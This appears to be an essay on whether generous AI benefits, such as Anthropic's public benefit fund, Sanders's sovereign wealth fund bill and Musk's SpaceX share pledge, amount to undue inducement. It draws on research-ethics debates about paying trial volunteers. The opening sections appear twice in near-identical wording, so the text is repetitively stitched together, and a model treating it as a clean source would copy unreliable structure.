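# Undue inducement and whether generous AI benefits corrupt public acceptance of risk

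## Undue inducement and the AI benefits on offer

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes the company as saying the fund might give to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticises the AI industry, responded the same day that Anthropic was "trying to curry public favor while still holding control", according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

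Marcus was complaining about the company's motives. A related complaint, which research ethicists have discussed for half a century, is that a large enough benefit may lead the people who receive it to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Ethicists call this undue inducement, and they usually have in mind a volunteer in a drug trial. The parallel worry about AI is that dividends, public shareholdings, free services or national investment could lead the public to tolerate the technology's risks, which range from lost jobs and cyberattacks to, in some researchers' view, human extinction. Public acceptance here means support, votes or a lack of opposition from people exposed to a risk, which is looser than the formal consent a research volunteer gives.

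### Undue inducement, coercion and exploitation

Discussions of undue inducement usually start with the Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote after the Tuskegee syphilis scandal and the government published in 1979. The Belmont Report says that consent must be voluntary and describes two ways of undermining it. Coercion is an overt threat of harm made to obtain compliance. Undue influence occurs through "an offer of an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward" or a similar overture. The report adds that an ordinarily acceptable inducement can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable.

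The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on human research, still requires investigators to minimise the possibility of coercion and undue influence. Under the 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, payment must not be so large that people take part against their better judgement. US regulators also tell the committees that review studies to leave payment out when weighing risks against benefits, so a large fee cannot make a dangerous study acceptable. None of these texts gives a figure for "too large", and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, goes wrong when someone accepts a large offer.

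A workable definition of an undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads someone, through bad judgement or a loss of free choice, to accept what they would otherwise refuse. For example, a student who would normally turn down a trial of a drug that can damage the liver might see a $10,000 fee and skip the page on side effects.

Coercion requires a threat. A prison doctor coerces an inmate by telling him that he will lose his parole hearing if he refuses the same trial, because the threat makes refusing worse than it was before. On the usual view, an offer that only adds an option is not coercion, however tempting it is. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, usually by giving too little, as when a company pays a homeless man $20 for a month of risky tests because it knows he will accept. The usual remedy for exploitation is to pay more, whereas someone worried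 about undue inducement will want to pay less or in some other way.

Some people object that AI payments are too small and others that they induce the public to accept risk, and the two complaints are easy to confuse. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times in May 2026, pointed out that developers built their models on the data and creative work of billions of people, often without asking or paying them. On that view, a dividend is overdue and the danger is that it will be too small. In the same column she argued that a dividend "would look cheap compared with the populist backlash". A critic worried about inducement could cite that line as evidence that the money is meant to quiet opposition. But Thorbecke meant it as advice, and the backlash she had in mind was mostly about jobs. Paying people for a loss they are likely to suffer is ordinary compensation,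 and it becomes an inducement only if it also gets them to drop objections they would otherwise have kept.

### Four ways a benefit could raise acceptance

The benefit might distort people's judgement of the risk. Someone who receives a yearly cheque from AI companies may come to think a serious accident is less likely than the evidence warrants, because the cheque gives them a reason to like the companies. This is an error of fact, so experimenters can look for it by paying people different amounts and comparing their estimates of the same risk.

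A person facing an irresistible offer sees the risk correctly and has a settled wish not to accept it, but takes the money anyway, as someone deep in debt might. This depends mainly on how much the sum matters to that person, which varies enormously between rich and poor households.

A change of interest involves no error. Suppose a woman who owns shares in an AI company votes against a moratorium because it would cost her money. She may be right about the odds of a disaster. Because she now profits from the activity, a risk that used to be a bad bargain for her has become a better one. One can call that corruption or the ordinary result of sharing benefits with the people who bear the risks, and much of the disagreement about AI dividends is about which description fits.

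Finally, money can buy silence. A grant agreement might forbid the recipient to criticise the donor. I would guess anyone who has worked for a charity would say that more often there is no such term, and an organisation that depends on a donor's money keeps quiet for fear of losing it.

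## Undue inducement and the AI benefits on offer

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, said it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) quotes the company as saying the fund might give to charities or make "direct distributions to specific populations". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, responded the same day that Anthropic was "trying to curry public favor while still holding control", according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

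Marcus was complaining about the company's motives. Research ethicists have discussed a related complaint for half a century, that a large enough benefit may lead the people who receive it to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. They call this undue inducement, and they usually have in mind a volunteer in a drug trial. The parallel worry about AI is that dividends, public shareholdings, free services or national investment could lead the public to tolerate the technology's risks, which include lost jobs, cyberattacks and, in some researchers' view, human extinction. Public acceptance here means support, votes or a lack of opposition from people exposed to a risk, which is looser than the consent a research volunteer signs.

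### Undue inducement, coercion and exploitation

Discussions of undue inducement usually start with the Belmont Report, which a US national commission wrote after the Tuskegee syphilis scandal and the government published in 1979. The report holds that consent must be voluntary and describes two things that undermine it. Coercion is an overt threat of harm, made to obtain compliance. Undue influence comes through "an offer of an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward" or a similar overture. The report adds that an ordinarily acceptable inducement can become undue if the person is especially vulnerable.

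The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on human research, still requires investigators to minimise the possibility of coercion and undue influence. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences prohibit payments so large that people take part against their better judgement. US regulators also tell the committees that review studies to leave payment out when they weigh risks against benefits, so a large payment cannot make a dangerous study acceptable. None of these texts gives a figure for how much is too much, and philosophers disagree about what, if anything, goes wrong when someone accepts a large offer.

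An undue inducement can be defined as an offer so attractive that it leads someone, through bad judgement or a loss of free choice, to accept what they would otherwise refuse. For example, a student who would normally turn down a trial of a drug that can damage the liver might see a fee of $10,000, skip the page on side effects and enrol.

Coercion requires a threat. A prison doctor who tells an inmate that he will lose his parole hearing if he refuses to join a medical trial is coercing him, because the threat makes refusal worse than it was before. An offer that only adds an option is not coercion on the usual view, however tempting it is. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, usually by giving too little, as when a company pays a homeless man $20 for a month of risky tests because it knows he will accept. The usual remedy for exploitation is to pay more, whereas someone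 worried about undue inducement will want to pay less, or to pay in some other way.

People object to AI dividends both as too small and as inducements, and the two objections are easy to confuse. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist writing in the Taipei Times in May 2026, pointed out that developers built their models on the data and creativity of billions of people, often without asking or paying them. On that view, a dividend is overdue and the danger is that it will be too small. In the same column, she argued that a dividend "would look cheap compared with the populist backlash". A critic worried about inducement could cite that line as a plain statement that the money is meant to head off opposition, though Thorbecke meant it as advice and the backlash she had in mind was mostly about jobs. Paying people for a loss they are likely to suffer is ordinary compensation, and it becomes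 an inducement only if it also gets them to drop objections they would otherwise have kept.

### Four ways a benefit could raise acceptance

The benefit might distort people's judgement of the risk. Someone who receives a yearly cheque from AI companies may think a serious accident less likely than the evidence warrants, because the cheque gives them a reason to like the companies. This is a factual error, so experimenters can look for it by paying people different amounts and comparing their estimates of the same risk.

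An irresistible offer overcomes a person's will without distorting their estimate of the risk. Someone deep in debt, for example, might see the risk correctly and have a settled wish not to accept it, but take the money anyway. How much the sum means to that person matters most here, and the same sum means far more to a poor household than to a rich one.

A change of interest involves no error. Suppose a woman who owns shares in an AI company votes against a moratorium because it would cost her money. She may be right about the odds of a disaster. The activity now pays her, so a risk that was not worth taking has become more worthwhile for her. One can call that corruption or the ordinary result of sharing benefits with the people who bear the risks, and much of the disagreement about AI dividends is over which description fits.

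Money can also buy silence. A grant agreement might forbid the recipient to criticise the donor. Often no such term is needed, because an organisation that depends on a donor's money keeps quiet for fear of losing it. Its staff may hold the same opinions as before, so an opinion poll would miss the effect.

Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others. Experiments with paid volunteers mostly test for distorted judgement and for irresistible offers, while studies of shareholders and dividend recipients mostly concern a change of interest. Offering money can also reduce support. Researchers have sometimes found this "bribe effect" where governments and companies offered communities cash to host a hazard and residents saw the money as an attempt to buy them.

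### The offers of 2026

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, proposed a Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. According to Boston 25 News, the fund would hold a stake in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay returns directly to people, even if they own no investments. A possible source of capital emerged in July, when the wire report *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026) relayed a Financial Times story that OpenAI's chief executive had suggested giving 5% of the company's equity to a US sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1–5% and reports that talks with White House officials began more than a year earlier. In October the Associated Press was still describing a proposal and some conversations with lawmakers. The plan would require nothing of citizens,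 but it would put the government in the awkward position of owning part of a company that it may also need to restrain.

President Trump took up the idea in June, when he said he would meet AI companies about a "partnership" that would give Americans equity. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted that no legal mechanism for it existed. His officials disagreed about its form. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the tax-advantaged investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Neither report gives the size of the stake or any condition on receiving it. In September, the Treasury issued temporary regulations that opened Trump Accounts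 to private gifts of stock.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would levy a one-time tax, payable in stock, equal to half the equity of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* puts the fund at about $7 trillion, with a 5% annual payout that Sanders estimates at more than $1,000 a person. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) also mentions money for housing and other public needs. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and could vote its shares to block decisions that are bad for the country.

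Because of that last power, the charge of buying acquiescence fits the bill poorly. Sanders also wants a national moratorium on AI data centres. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* reproduces his statement to the press that Americans must be able to slow the technology down. But his bill would still give every citizen an income that depends on the companies' success, a problem The New Republic noticed at once. TAG24 gave the bill virtually no chance of passing Congress.

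By May Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for the House in New York and co-author of that state's frontier AI safety law, had proposed an "AI dividend" that would start only "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* lists the funding sources: a tax on AI consumption, equity in the leading developers, and changes to the tax code so that it rewards labour-saving AI investment less. Some of the money would go to workforce training and independent oversight of AI. The plan was a campaign memo, not a statute, and the details Axios reported included no payment amount. Bores calls the scheme insurance. A payment that arrives only after the harm is unlikely to act as a bribe, although people who know they are insured do sometimes take less care. In South Korea, the presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested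 a similar citizens' dividend from excess AI tax revenue, and had to clarify his post after an uproar and some market volatility.

Anthropic's fund is the furthest along of the companies' public funds, but it has not yet named an individual recipient. The October terms required stockholder approval for the 5% and let the board choose to add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* found no eligibility criteria and no timetable for payments. The company bars the fund from using its equity for lobbying or political donations. The fund is to be a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. This exempts it from the rule that a US foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment, and from some of a foundation's disclosure duties. Marcus therefore had a point about control and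 openness.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Accounts of the fund since then differ slightly. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) still reports that the company plans to dedicate the 5%, but UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the fund has received nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each. It also puts the next 2% step at about $124.50 a share, 50% above the $83 listing price. Stockholder approval was never likely to be a serious obstacle, because the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

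Anthropic has not asked the public for anything in exchange. The Business Times' *Anthropic to shift some shares into new 'public good' fund* reports that it even gave US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. A company that wanted people to forget about the risks would be unlikely to do this. But Anthropic may also want goodwill, and the bill would have little effect on the company if Congress ignored it.

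Elon Musk responded to the Anthropic announcement by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public", as quoted in The National. On 19 October he promised one share of SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to every child in America. On 25 November he doubled the gift. SpaceX will issue one new share for each "currently active" Trump Account, and Musk will match it from his own holdings. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, values the two shares at about $255 a child, or nearly $18 billion across 70 million accounts. SpaceX is to transfer its shares in December 2026 and Musk his in June 2027, when the lockup on his stock ends. The day after doubling the gift, he promised another share every year, without explaining how that would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, notes that SpaceX's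 share price had fallen about 13% since Musk's first promise.

It is still unclear how many children will get anything. CBS News' *Elon Musk and SpaceX pledge two shares per U.S. child* says that an account becomes active only once a parent claims it. But International Business Times UK's *Not Every US Child Qualifies for Elon Musk's SpaceX Shares* (2026) says that tax rules already treat the automatically created accounts as active, and that SpaceX has not explained which meaning of "active" it intends. The Treasury opened more than 60 million of the 70 million accounts automatically, so the size of the gift could differ several-fold depending on the definition. SpaceX also warned that the transfer may need outside approvals.

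The only requirement is that parents who want to manage an account prove their identity. Nobody has to hold or withhold an opinion about AI. But families generally cannot sell donated stock for five years or until the account's childhood growth period ends, whichever comes first. A child could spend a cash gift and forget the donor, but these children will hold a stake in one company for years. They will have almost no say in the company, since Lin reports that Musk keeps roughly 82% of the votes.

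Companies also offer services and investment. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid version of its chatbot, if they signed up during a promotional period. In return, OpenAI gets a user account and, unless the user opts out, conversations it can use for training. The following month Microsoft announced that it would invest $17.5 billion in India over four years, largely in cloud and AI infrastructure. Microsoft expects to earn money from what it builds, so India gets jobs and computing capacity rather than the shares an American child would get.

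Smaller gifts to organisations may deserve more suspicion than their size suggests. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Corps programme places paid fellows with nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations a $10,000 grant each, plus free credits to use Claude. In November the company gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, separately from its fund. A nonprofit that has rebuilt its work around free credits has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, yet one would expect some nonprofits and city officials to speak up about AI. No report of either gift mentions a condition that recipients avoid criticising the company, and there is no sign so far that any recipient has gone quiet.

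### How much money this is per person

The table below divides the headline sums, which run to billions and trillions of dollars, equally among the roughly 340 million people in the United States. The $75–100 billion range for Anthropic's 5% stake comes from International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026) and is based on an assumed company value of $1.5–2 trillion. The OpenAI row uses the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives.

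| Proposal | Calculation | Per person | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 5% of $7 trillion = $350 billion | about $1,000 | every year |
| Anthropic fund, if it gave everything away | $75–100 billion | about $220–295 | once |
| Anthropic fund, if it paid out 5% a year | $3.75–5 billion | about $11–15 | every year |
| Altman's 5% of OpenAI, if the state gave everything away | $42.5 billion | about $125 | once |
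| SpaceX and Musk | two shares at $127.44 | about $255 per child | once, with a further share each year if Musk keeps his promise |

The figures in the second and fourth rows are generous to the companies. Anthropic has never suggested dividing its whole fund among all Americans, and doing so would leave nothing for the next year. If the fund paid out like an endowment, each person would get roughly the price of a lunch.

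Most of these sums are too small to be irresistible. It is hard to imagine anyone giving up a settled objection to AI for $15 a year, or even for a single payment of $255. The Sanders dividend is much larger, at about $4,000 a year for a family of four. That is around 5% of the median American household's income and 16% of the income of a family living on $25,000. If a referendum made that payment depend on approving some risky project, a poor family might well find it very hard to vote no. Nobody has proposed such a referendum. Under every plan in the table, people get the money whatever they think of AI, and turning it down would not remove them from the risk.

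Whether a payment changes a person's interests depends on what else they have at stake. If faster AI development adds one percentage point to a $50,000-a-year worker's chance of losing a year's pay, it costs her $500 on average, about twice what Musk and SpaceX would give her child. The Sanders dividend would cover a rise of two percentage points each year. These rough sums ignore other benefits AI might bring her, such as cheaper services or better medicine, but they suggest that a well-informed, self-interested person would not change sides for most of what companies have offered so far. The case for changing sides would be stronger if people expected the payments to grow. Musk called his first gift "the first of many", and Anthropic's fund is designed to take a larger share of the company as the company's value rises.

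Distorted judgement may depend less on the size of the payment. If owning one share is enough to make people feel they are on a company's side, then $127 could distort their judgement as much as $1,000, and the effect would not show up in any calculation of household budgets.

The benefits also carry an unwritten condition, because most of them are shares, or payments from a fund of shares, and their value depends on how AI companies fare. A law that slowed the companies would probably reduce the value of Sanders's dividend, Anthropic's fund and the children's SpaceX stock. Bores's plan is a partial exception, because a tax on AI use would bring in money even if the developers' share prices fell, and because his payments begin only once workers have lost out.

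## When a large offer wrongs the person who accepts it

Ezekiel Emanuel, an American oncologist and bioethicist, has argued that large payments to research volunteers do not wrong them. In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), he wrote that charges of undue inducement in clinical research are "almost always mistaken" and that a trial which meets the usual ethical requirements cannot unduly induce anyone. He returned to the subject in 2005 in *Undue Inducement: Nonsense on Stilts?* Anyone who thinks generous benefits corrupt the people who accept them has to explain where his argument goes wrong.

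### Emanuel's argument

For Emanuel, an inducement is undue only if it meets four conditions. Someone offers a good, such as money or medical care. The good is so valuable that the offer is very hard to turn down. The offer leads the person to use poor judgement. That poor judgement leads the person to take on a serious risk of harm. Suppose a student joins a harmless sleep study because she can think of nothing but the $5,000 payment. She may have decided badly, but the payment is not undue by Emanuel's conditions, because she is in no danger.

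Emanuel then argues that no payment in an approved trial is large enough to be undue. Before a trial recruits anyone, an independent committee has to find its risks reasonable without counting the payment. Risks that are reasonable for an unpaid volunteer remain reasonable when the volunteer is paid. So nobody in an approved trial faces an unreasonable risk of serious harm, and without that risk, one of the four conditions for undue inducement is missing.

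The lawyers and bioethicists Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch later joined Emanuel in defending this view. Their paper, *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, distinguishes a mere influence, which gets someone to do a reasonable thing she might otherwise have skipped, from an undue one, which gets her to do something unreasonably against her interests. They think money can only be a mere influence in a trial that has passed a competent review. If the trial turns out to be unreasonably dangerous, the review committee is at fault. Researchers should not have recruited anyone for it, paid or unpaid, and a smaller fee would not have made it safer.

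In Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, Stuart Rennie discusses a version of the argument that Emanuel and colleagues published in the Lancet. He observes that the condition about serious risk is "doing all the ethical work" and that the argument sets no limit on payment. Researchers could in principle offer volunteers a fortune to join a low-risk study, provided the study is ethically sound.

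Rennie's tone suggests that he found this a little absurd, but it does follow if the committee really ignores the money. London, Borasky and Bhan (2012), in *Improving Ethical Review of Research Involving Incentives for Health Promotion*, point out that otherwise a sponsor could buy approval even for a dangerous trial that taught doctors nothing. Emanuel's relaxed view of payment therefore depends on his strictness about risk. Chi, Owino and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, note that some ethicists doubt committees are reliable enough for this role. For AI, no comparable committee approves the risks before companies offer the public a benefit.

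### What a misjudged risk costs

A numerical example helps distinguish a bad decision from a tempting offer. Economists price small risks using the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 to do a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying, the job will kill one of them on average, and the group will have received $10 million for the risk. That total is the value of a statistical life, and US regulators use figures of roughly this size. At $10 million, the cost of a risk to one person is $10 million multiplied by her chance of death.

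The table shows four versions of an offer to the same woman.

| Payment | Risk of death she believes in | True risk | True cost of the risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | she refuses, and is right to |
| $1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | she accepts, and loses $9,000 in expectation |
| $1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $500 | she accepts, and gains $500 |
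| $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | she accepts, and gains $10,000 |

She makes a mistake only when someone has misled her into thinking that a 1-in-1,000 risk is 1 in 20,000. She then puts the cost at $500, so $1,000 looks like a good deal. The $20,000 offer is far more tempting, and she would be unwise to turn it down, but she understands the risk and comes out ahead. So an offer can be too good to refuse and still not be undue.

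The misled woman in the example loses only if the researchers pay her more than the $500 she thinks the risk costs her and less than the $10,000 it really costs her. If they had paid her $15,000, she would have come out $5,000 ahead while still believing the wrong figure. Whoever misled her would still have wronged her, because she had a right to the truth. But whenever a volunteer ends up worse off because she misjudged a risk, the researchers have paid her too little for taking it. Cutting the payment protects her only if it makes her refuse.

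This method works for small risks to individuals who can weigh them against money. It breaks down as the risk grows, because most people would not give up their lives for $10 million, which they could not spend once dead. It does not work at all for a risk that everyone will die. Multiplying $10 million by eight billion people gives $80 quadrillion, but nobody could pay that sum, nobody would be left to receive it, and the calculation omits everyone who would have been born later.

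An example from the philosophers Jonathan Anomaly and Julian Savulescu comes close to the limit of the method. In *Compensation for cures* (2019), they defend paying any amount to volunteers in "challenge studies", in which researchers deliberately infect people to test a treatment. They imagine a valuable trial with a 10% chance of death that few people will join for $10,000, and ask how an expert could know whether another $5,000 would stop someone thinking clearly. Probably no expert could. But even the simple arithmetic above values a 10% chance of death at $1 million, so $10,000 and $15,000 are both terrible offers unless the volunteer has strong reasons besides the money. A committee can see that without knowing whether the money has clouded anyone's thinking, and under Emanuel's rule it would have to ask whether the trial should go ahead at all.

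### Clouded judgement and concealment

Christine Grady, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, argued in 2001 that researchers should not be allowed to offer large sums simply to entice people, outbid other studies or make up for risk. She warned that such sums can "distort judgment and push people toward deception", in a passage quoted by Anomaly and Savulescu. London and colleagues describe the distortion as a kind of myopia, in which the volunteer focuses on getting the money and stops attending to the risks and burdens.

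Emanuel's argument answers only part of this worry, because it shows that a volunteer who is thinking about the money will not come to unreasonable harm in a well-reviewed trial, but not that she has given valid consent. A surgeon does something wrong by operating on a patient who does not understand the operation, even if it is safe and sensible. A researcher who enrols a volunteer who has not taken in the risks is in a similar position. So even in an approved trial, it matters whether large payments cloud people's judgement.

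Experiments can test this, and their results have mostly been reassuring, although *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* did find some of the behavioural effects that critics predicted. Anomaly and Savulescu add that if money did cloud some people's judgement, committee members would struggle to identify those people, because they know much less about each volunteer than the volunteer does. They expect committees to impose their own preferences in the name of protection. This is a good reason not to let committees guess how large a payment would cloud someone's judgement, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because researchers can check directly whether people have understood. The team that Chi and colleagues studied in Kenya gave volunteers a quiz before a study that infected healthy adults with malaria.

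Ruth Macklin, another bioethicist, raised a more awkward problem in 1981. Trials exclude people who would face excessive risks, such as someone with a weak heart. A large payment gives that person a reason to hide the condition. If he succeeds, he runs a risk the committee never approved for him, even though it made no error. Emanuel's conclusion does not cover him, because its main premise is false in his case.

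Largent and Fernandez Lynch accept this. A table in *Paying Research Participants* (2017) lists people who could still be open to undue influence after a proper review. It includes people who deceive researchers and "idiosyncratic" people, who face an unusual but foreseeable risk in a trial and whom the entry criteria fail to exclude. An example might be a concert violinist in a trial with a small chance of causing lasting numbness in the fingers. The review committee was right that the risk was reasonable for people in general, but numbness would harm the violinist much more.

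These exceptions may not count strongly against large payments. Volunteers sometimes lie about their medical histories, the drugs they take and the other trials they have joined. But it is unclear whether they lie more for larger sums, and blood tests and shared registers of volunteers would catch many of them at any level of payment. The violinist needs a better conversation with the researchers. A committee that cut everyone's fee to protect these few people would underpay the rest.

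### Underpayment and risky jobs

Largent and Fernandez Lynch think that underpaying volunteers is a more likely wrong than overpaying them. They want committees to ask whether payments are high enough instead of assuming they are too high. A drug company may earn a great deal from a trial whose volunteers spent weeks in a clinic giving blood. If a committee keeps the volunteers' pay low to avoid tempting poor people, those people will still volunteer and bear the same burdens for less money.

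This view has gained support. In July 2025, 64 researchers, lawyers and patient advocates signed an open letter against "payment conservatism", the habit of paying research participants as little as possible. The letter, *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* (Abadie, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), argues that this habit is unfair and does not convincingly protect anyone.

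The habit seems to come from a very broad idea of what counts as undue. Largent, Grady and colleagues (2012), in *Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement*, surveyed 610 American research-ethics professionals, just over a third of whom were serving on a review committee. Almost all (98%) agreed that a payment is an undue influence if it distorts a person's view of the risks and benefits. But 81% also said that a payment is undue if it merely gets someone to take part who otherwise would not. By that standard, every incentive that works is undue. The survey dates from 2010 and had a response rate of only 44%, so it may not describe committees today.

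Few people apply the same standard to work. The survey paper suggests that its respondents would probably not object if a $1,000 fee persuaded a bioethicist to give a talk she would otherwise have declined. It also suggests that many professionals may hold research to a special rule, perhaps because they think volunteers should act from altruism. Only 37% of respondents thought it acceptable to pay healthy volunteers as compensation for risk. Yet miners and scaffolders routinely receive what Anomaly and Savulescu call "danger money", and most people would think it worse if they did not.

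Emanuel, Savulescu, and Largent and colleagues all rely on this comparison with paid work. Most people work because they need the money, and many would stop if they didn't. Society lets them mine coal, build skyscrapers and join the army for money, and some of these jobs are more dangerous than an approved trial. The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that money makes a choice involuntary whenever it is the deciding reason. It is weaker evidence that research payments are acceptable, because people may tolerate things in the labour market that they shouldn't. Erik Malmqvist, for example, objects that volunteers in early drug trials are paid to lie still and endure things, and so miss what makes a job worth having, such as skill, company and recognition. Largent and colleagues reply that plenty of ordinary jobs are no more fulfilling. Malmqvist wants volunteers to be paid more,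 so that they can look for those goods elsewhere in their lives.

### Incentives as a form of power

In *Strings Attached* (2012), Ruth Grant, a political theorist at Duke University, treats incentives as a form of power. Like force and persuasion, they are a way for some people to get others to do what they want. She rejects the assumption that an incentive is simply a trade, acceptable as long as both parties are willing. Instead, she judges incentives like other uses of power, asking whether the purpose is legitimate, whether the response is voluntary, and what the incentive does to the character of the people involved.

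Plea bargaining, one of her cases, shows why willingness may not be enough. A prosecutor offers a defendant two years in prison if he pleads guilty, when he could get ten after a trial. The defendant may weigh the odds perfectly and accept with relief. But if he is innocent, the prosecutor has badly misused her power. An economist who checked only whether the defendant preferred the deal to a trial would miss that.

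With the bioethicist Jeremy Sugarman, Grant applied this approach to medical research. They worried most about incentives that are large because people strongly dislike the study, particularly on principle. *Ethics of Buying DNA* cites them for the view that such incentives fail to respect people's values, beliefs and preferences. A Jehovah's Witness who believes that accepting donated blood is a grave sin might be offered $50,000 to join a very safe transfusion study, and agree after a bad week. She understands the risk, and the committee was right to call it reasonable. Emanuel would have no grounds to object, but many people will feel that the researchers treated her badly.

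One reply is that the woman may want the $50,000 for her daughter's education, and caring about her daughter is as much a part of her as her religion is. When two of her values conflict, respecting her seems to mean letting her choose between them. A researcher who withheld the offer for her own good would be deciding for her which value should take priority. The case is still uncomfortable because the researchers chose the sum to get past her objection and made no attempt to answer it. That supports Grant's claim that the payer's purpose matters, but it does not show that the woman's choice was not free.

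Joseph Millum and Michael Garnett describe a related idea, "coercion as subjection". A person in dire need may have to serve the researchers' purposes, which she does not share, and so lose some freedom even though the money leaves her better off overall. Largent and colleagues answer that the researchers did not remove her other options. They say she was poor before the researchers arrived, and the offer lets her escape some of the misery without taking an unacceptable risk. They are right about coercion, since the researchers have neither threatened her nor made her poor. Whether the researchers may take advantage of her poverty is a question about exploitation, and Millum and Garnett, like Malmqvist, think paying her more would partly make amends.

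Grant's test of character is the hardest to apply. People who might have volunteered out of public spirit may come to expect a fee, and researchers who can always buy agreement may stop explaining themselves. Both effects are plausible, but they build up slowly across many offers, so a committee reviewing a single trial could hardly detect them. They also don't depend much on the size of the payment. On Grant's view, a $50 payment for a bad purpose can be worse than a $50,000 payment for a good one.

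### Offers that people cannot resist

*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed recent case for a limit. It gives up the two traditional objections, accepting that large incentives do not distort people's view of risk, that review keeps the risks reasonable, and that better safeguards can deal with concealment. Its main objection is to irresistible offers. Someone might distrust a hospital, strongly wish to stay out of its trials, and enrol anyway because she needs the money. The paper argues that the researchers running the trial have then controlled her decision and failed to respect her, even if the trial is perfectly safe.

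This avoids Emanuel's argument because it does not depend on his condition about serious harm. Earlier writers had noticed that money can control people, but usually treated this as a problem only if it also led them to accept or overlook a risk. Al and colleagues drop that requirement, and they seem right to. If a hospital paid people to sit in an empty room, and one of them came only because she could not bring herself to refuse, the room's safety would not show that she had come freely.

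They think only some reluctant volunteers act involuntarily, and they use the philosopher John Christman's account of authenticity to identify which ones. On this account, a decision is inauthentic if the person would feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to make it. A man who joins a trial to pay for a holiday, and would cheerfully say so, has decided authentically. The decision is inauthentic if a woman looks back and feels that, because of the money, it wasn't really her own.

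Alienation is hard to observe, so Al and colleagues suggest measuring regret and dropout. If either is more common in a trial with a large incentive than in a similar trial with a small one, some volunteers may have joined against their will. They present both measures only as proxies, and regret is a fairly poor one. A volunteer may regret a trial she joined freely because it gave her a week of headaches. Another may have felt overpowered at the time but have no regrets because the money paid her rent.

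Dropout has a more serious flaw, because it could fall when the incentive keeps people in a trial against their wishes. If researchers pay only those who finish, a larger sum gives unhappy volunteers a stronger reason to stay. In the survey by Largent, Grady and colleagues, 84% of respondents worried that a substantial payment would have this effect. Researchers could avoid it by paying the whole incentive at enrolment, so that volunteers lose no money by leaving. Even then, regret and dropout would show that an offer had been too large only after people had taken part.

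Until better evidence arrives, Al and colleagues propose a limit of about 100 euros on incentives, by which they mean money whose sole purpose is to persuade. The limit does not cover reimbursement of expenses or compensation for time and inconvenience. They also use this distinction to answer the charge of exploitation, arguing that volunteers have a claim to fair compensation but not to an incentive, so withholding one does not deprive them of anything they are owed.

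In the Kenyan malaria study, the researchers paid volunteers about $20 a day for up to 25 days in a residence. The rate was based partly on the minimum wage and was meant to cover lost income and the burdens of the study. Almost all of this counted as compensation, so the 100-euro limit would not have applied to it. Yet Chi and colleagues report that the money was one of the main reasons most people were keen to join. Many were anxious during screening, and some were plainly disappointed when the researchers turned them away. If the problem is that people can't resist the money, it is hard to see why listing it as compensation would make it harmless. The limit also ignores differences in income, since 100 euros is more than five days' payment at the Kenyan rate but would matter little to a well-paid lawyer in Amsterdam.

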